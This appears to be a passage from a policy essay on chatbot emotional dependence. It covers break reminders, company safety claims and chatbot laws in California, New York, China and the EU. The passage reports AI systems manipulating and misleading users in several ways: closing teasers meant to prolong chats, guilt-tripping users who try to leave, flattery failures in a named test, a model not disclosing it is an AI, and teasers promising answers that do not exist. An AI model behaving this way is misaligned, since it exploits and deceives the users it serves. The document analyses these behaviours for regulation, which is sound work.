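ChatGPT has had break reminders since August 2025, and several laws now require something similar. Nobody appears to have published a trial of whether they change how long people talk or how they feel. Reminders set at long intervals will miss most users. Someone who talks to a chatbot for 40 minutes every evening spends about 243 hours a year with it, but never sees a reminder that appears three hours into a session.

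**A less emotional default.** The four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, a fairly direct test, suggests that a less emotional default would reduce attachment a little but wouldn't measurably improve the average user's health. It would affect reliance less, since reliance depended more on the topic than on the chatbot's tone.

**Control over follow-up suggestions.** A setting that turns off closing offers and teasers would suit people who find them irritating, if it worked better than the one the TechRadar writer tried. But it would mostly help people who have already noticed the problem. Someone who keeps typing "yes, tell me" at midnight is unlikely to look for it, which is a reason to have teasers off by default.

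**Referral to people.** Shi and colleagues propose that chatbots regularly prompt users to take a worry to a friend, relative or professional. They would also have chatbots tell users when a conversation has moved from a task to emotional support, and limit how much they remember from one emotional conversation to the next. They report no trial of any of these measures. A prompt might get Dana to ring her sister, but it could also feel dismissive, especially to someone who can't afford a therapist. The case for limiting memory looks weaker, because memory mattered little in Kirk's trial and some long-term users value it highly.

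A company could test all six in randomised trials. Shorter conversations alone would not prove success, so it would also need to ask participants some months later how lonely they were and whom they had talked to.

### What companies say they do

The most specific figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. That would be about 1.2 million of the 800 million weekly users the company reported at the time. OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models. In OpenAI's automated test on more than 1,000 difficult conversations, an updated GPT-5 behaved as intended 97% of the time, up from 50% for the previous version.

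That is a large improvement, but OpenAI chose the test's conversations and defined the right answers. An outside test of a different model and a different behaviour had a less encouraging result. Huang and colleagues checked GPT-6 Astra's replies when users seemed to treat it as a real person. In 58.9% of these checks, it failed to make clear that it was an AI. Neither figure measures whether users became less dependent.

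Anthropic wrote in its January 2026 constitution for Claude that it wants Claude to be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about us is. Claude may give emotional support but should also show that it cares about the person having other sources of support. Training may not achieve these aims. Claude Opus 4.7, released three months after the constitution, broke the rule against flattery in 69% of the relevant checks in the EUDAIMONIA test's longer conversations.

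Character.AI banned people under 18 from open-ended chat in late 2025, as *CompanionBench* notes. A ban ends a teenager's use of that app, but some teenagers will lose a companion they were attached to, and others will move to a different app.

### What the law covers

Most of the rules in force in December 2026 deal with suicide, the protection of children and chatbots passing themselves off as human. None clearly forbids a general assistant from ending its answers with teasers.

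The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers chatbots that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over repeated conversations. Companies must say that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Every three hours, they must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000.

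Much emotional support begins on general assistants, so it matters whether the law covers them. The law exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity, and people use ChatGPT for more than that. Bass, Berry & Sims, a law firm, adds that outside the exemptions, whether the law applies does not depend on a chatbot's purpose. ChatGPT therefore seems to be covered, though Shi and colleagues want the text to make this clear. The teasers would still be legal, because the law does not address attempts to prolong a conversation.

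*N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) has required companies since November 2025 to tell users of AI companions that they are not communicating with a human, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours. The notice doesn't have to suggest a break. Companies also need a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* explains that New York's definition of a companion is slightly narrower than California's because it refers to retaining a user's history and starting unsolicited prompts. An assistant with memory might qualify, but again no provision deals with teasers.

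In 2026, New York's legislature passed a stricter bill for users under 18. According to Fox Rothschild, another law firm, it bars companion chatbots from flattering minors, making emotional appeals to them or implying a relationship with them. The bill appears to have become law, since the state's online index of its *General Business Law* now lists the article it creates. It comes close to regulating emotional engagement, but it may not cover a teaser about haircuts, which is neither flattery nor an emotional appeal.

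China's rules on human-like AI services, in force since 15 July 2026, go furthest. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) summarises them, and City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026) is a full Japanese translation. Companies may not make addiction or the replacement of social contact a goal of the service. They also may not pander to users in ways that create emotional dependence and damage their real relationships. When a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly and may not carry on the conversation to keep them there, which bans the manipulative goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues found. Users must also get a reminder after every two hours of continuous use. Latham & Watkins' summary ties this to users who show signs of dependence, but in City-Yuwa's translation it applies to everyone.

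In February, when the rules were still a draft, Carnegie Endowment (2026) said it was unclear whether they would cover only companions or virtually all chatbots. The final text exempts question-answering services and work assistants that involve no continuing emotional interaction. An assistant that someone like Dana confides in every night arguably does involve such interaction. But the rules probably wouldn't cover a teaser at the end of a recipe, since the user hasn't asked to leave and the exchange isn't emotional. Fines are small, at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) even when someone is harmed, though regulators can also order a company to stop providing the service.

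**The European Union.** Article 5 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans some manipulative techniques in any AI system, including general assistants. The ban applies only if the technique is subliminal, manipulative or deceptive, seriously impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Distorting people's choices need not be the system's objective, as long as it has that effect. A companion chatbot that threatens suicide to stop a vulnerable user from leaving is a much more plausible violation than a teaser that takes up a minute and a half of someone's time, which is very unlikely to count as significant harm.

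**The US Federal Trade Commission.** In September 2025 the commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and the developer of Character.AI, to explain how they make money from engagement and how they test companion chatbots for harm, especially to children. The inquiry only collects information, but the commission can already act against deceptive business practices. Chen and Hiniker describe the precedent of Match Group, a dating company that used "someone likes you" teasers to sell subscriptions and is now under a permanent order restricting deceptive advertising. A chatbot that promises a life-changing hack it doesn't have, and charges for the message that is supposed to reveal it, looks similar. A free teaser followed by a real answer would be much harder to challenge as deceptive.

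### Objections

Adults can decide for themselves how to spend their evenings, and many want a chatbot that is affectionate and asks questions. This is a good argument against banning warmth, especially since Kirk's trial found that it did no harm to health on average. It is a weaker argument against better defaults. Huang and colleagues let an informed adult override every rule in their code, for instance by asking for role-play. Dana can still keep typing after a complete answer or a clean ending, and so loses nothing from these defaults.

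Restrictions could also hurt isolated people who find relief in talking to a companion chatbot. Singh and colleagues cite a study in which some Replika users said their chatbot had stopped their suicidal thoughts. This risk is a serious objection to sudden bans, deleted memories and chatbots that respond coldly when someone confides in them. The distress that Do and colleagues found among users after companies disrupted their companions supports the objection, and China's rules now address part of the problem by requiring advance notice when a service closes. The objection doesn't apply to a ban on chatbots guilt-tripping users who say goodnight, because those users have already had the conversation that comforted them.

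The hardest problem is defining manipulation. "You're leaving already?" can be a tactic or a pleasantry, and two capable judging models differed by 30 percentage points on how many replies contained a hook. China's ban on excessive pandering leaves much to the regulator's judgment. Broad definitions can also cover useful products. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* reports that a business group complained New York's bill would in effect cut minors off from essential online tools.

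Lawmakers can avoid much of this by regulating acts that an outsider can observe, such as a chatbot continuing to talk after the user asked to leave, or an app charging for an answer it promised and never gave. Withholding information is harder to judge, because a good tutor holds back the solution and a storyteller holds back the ending. A rule against withholding would need an exception for users who want to wait, and it should allow questions that help people think.
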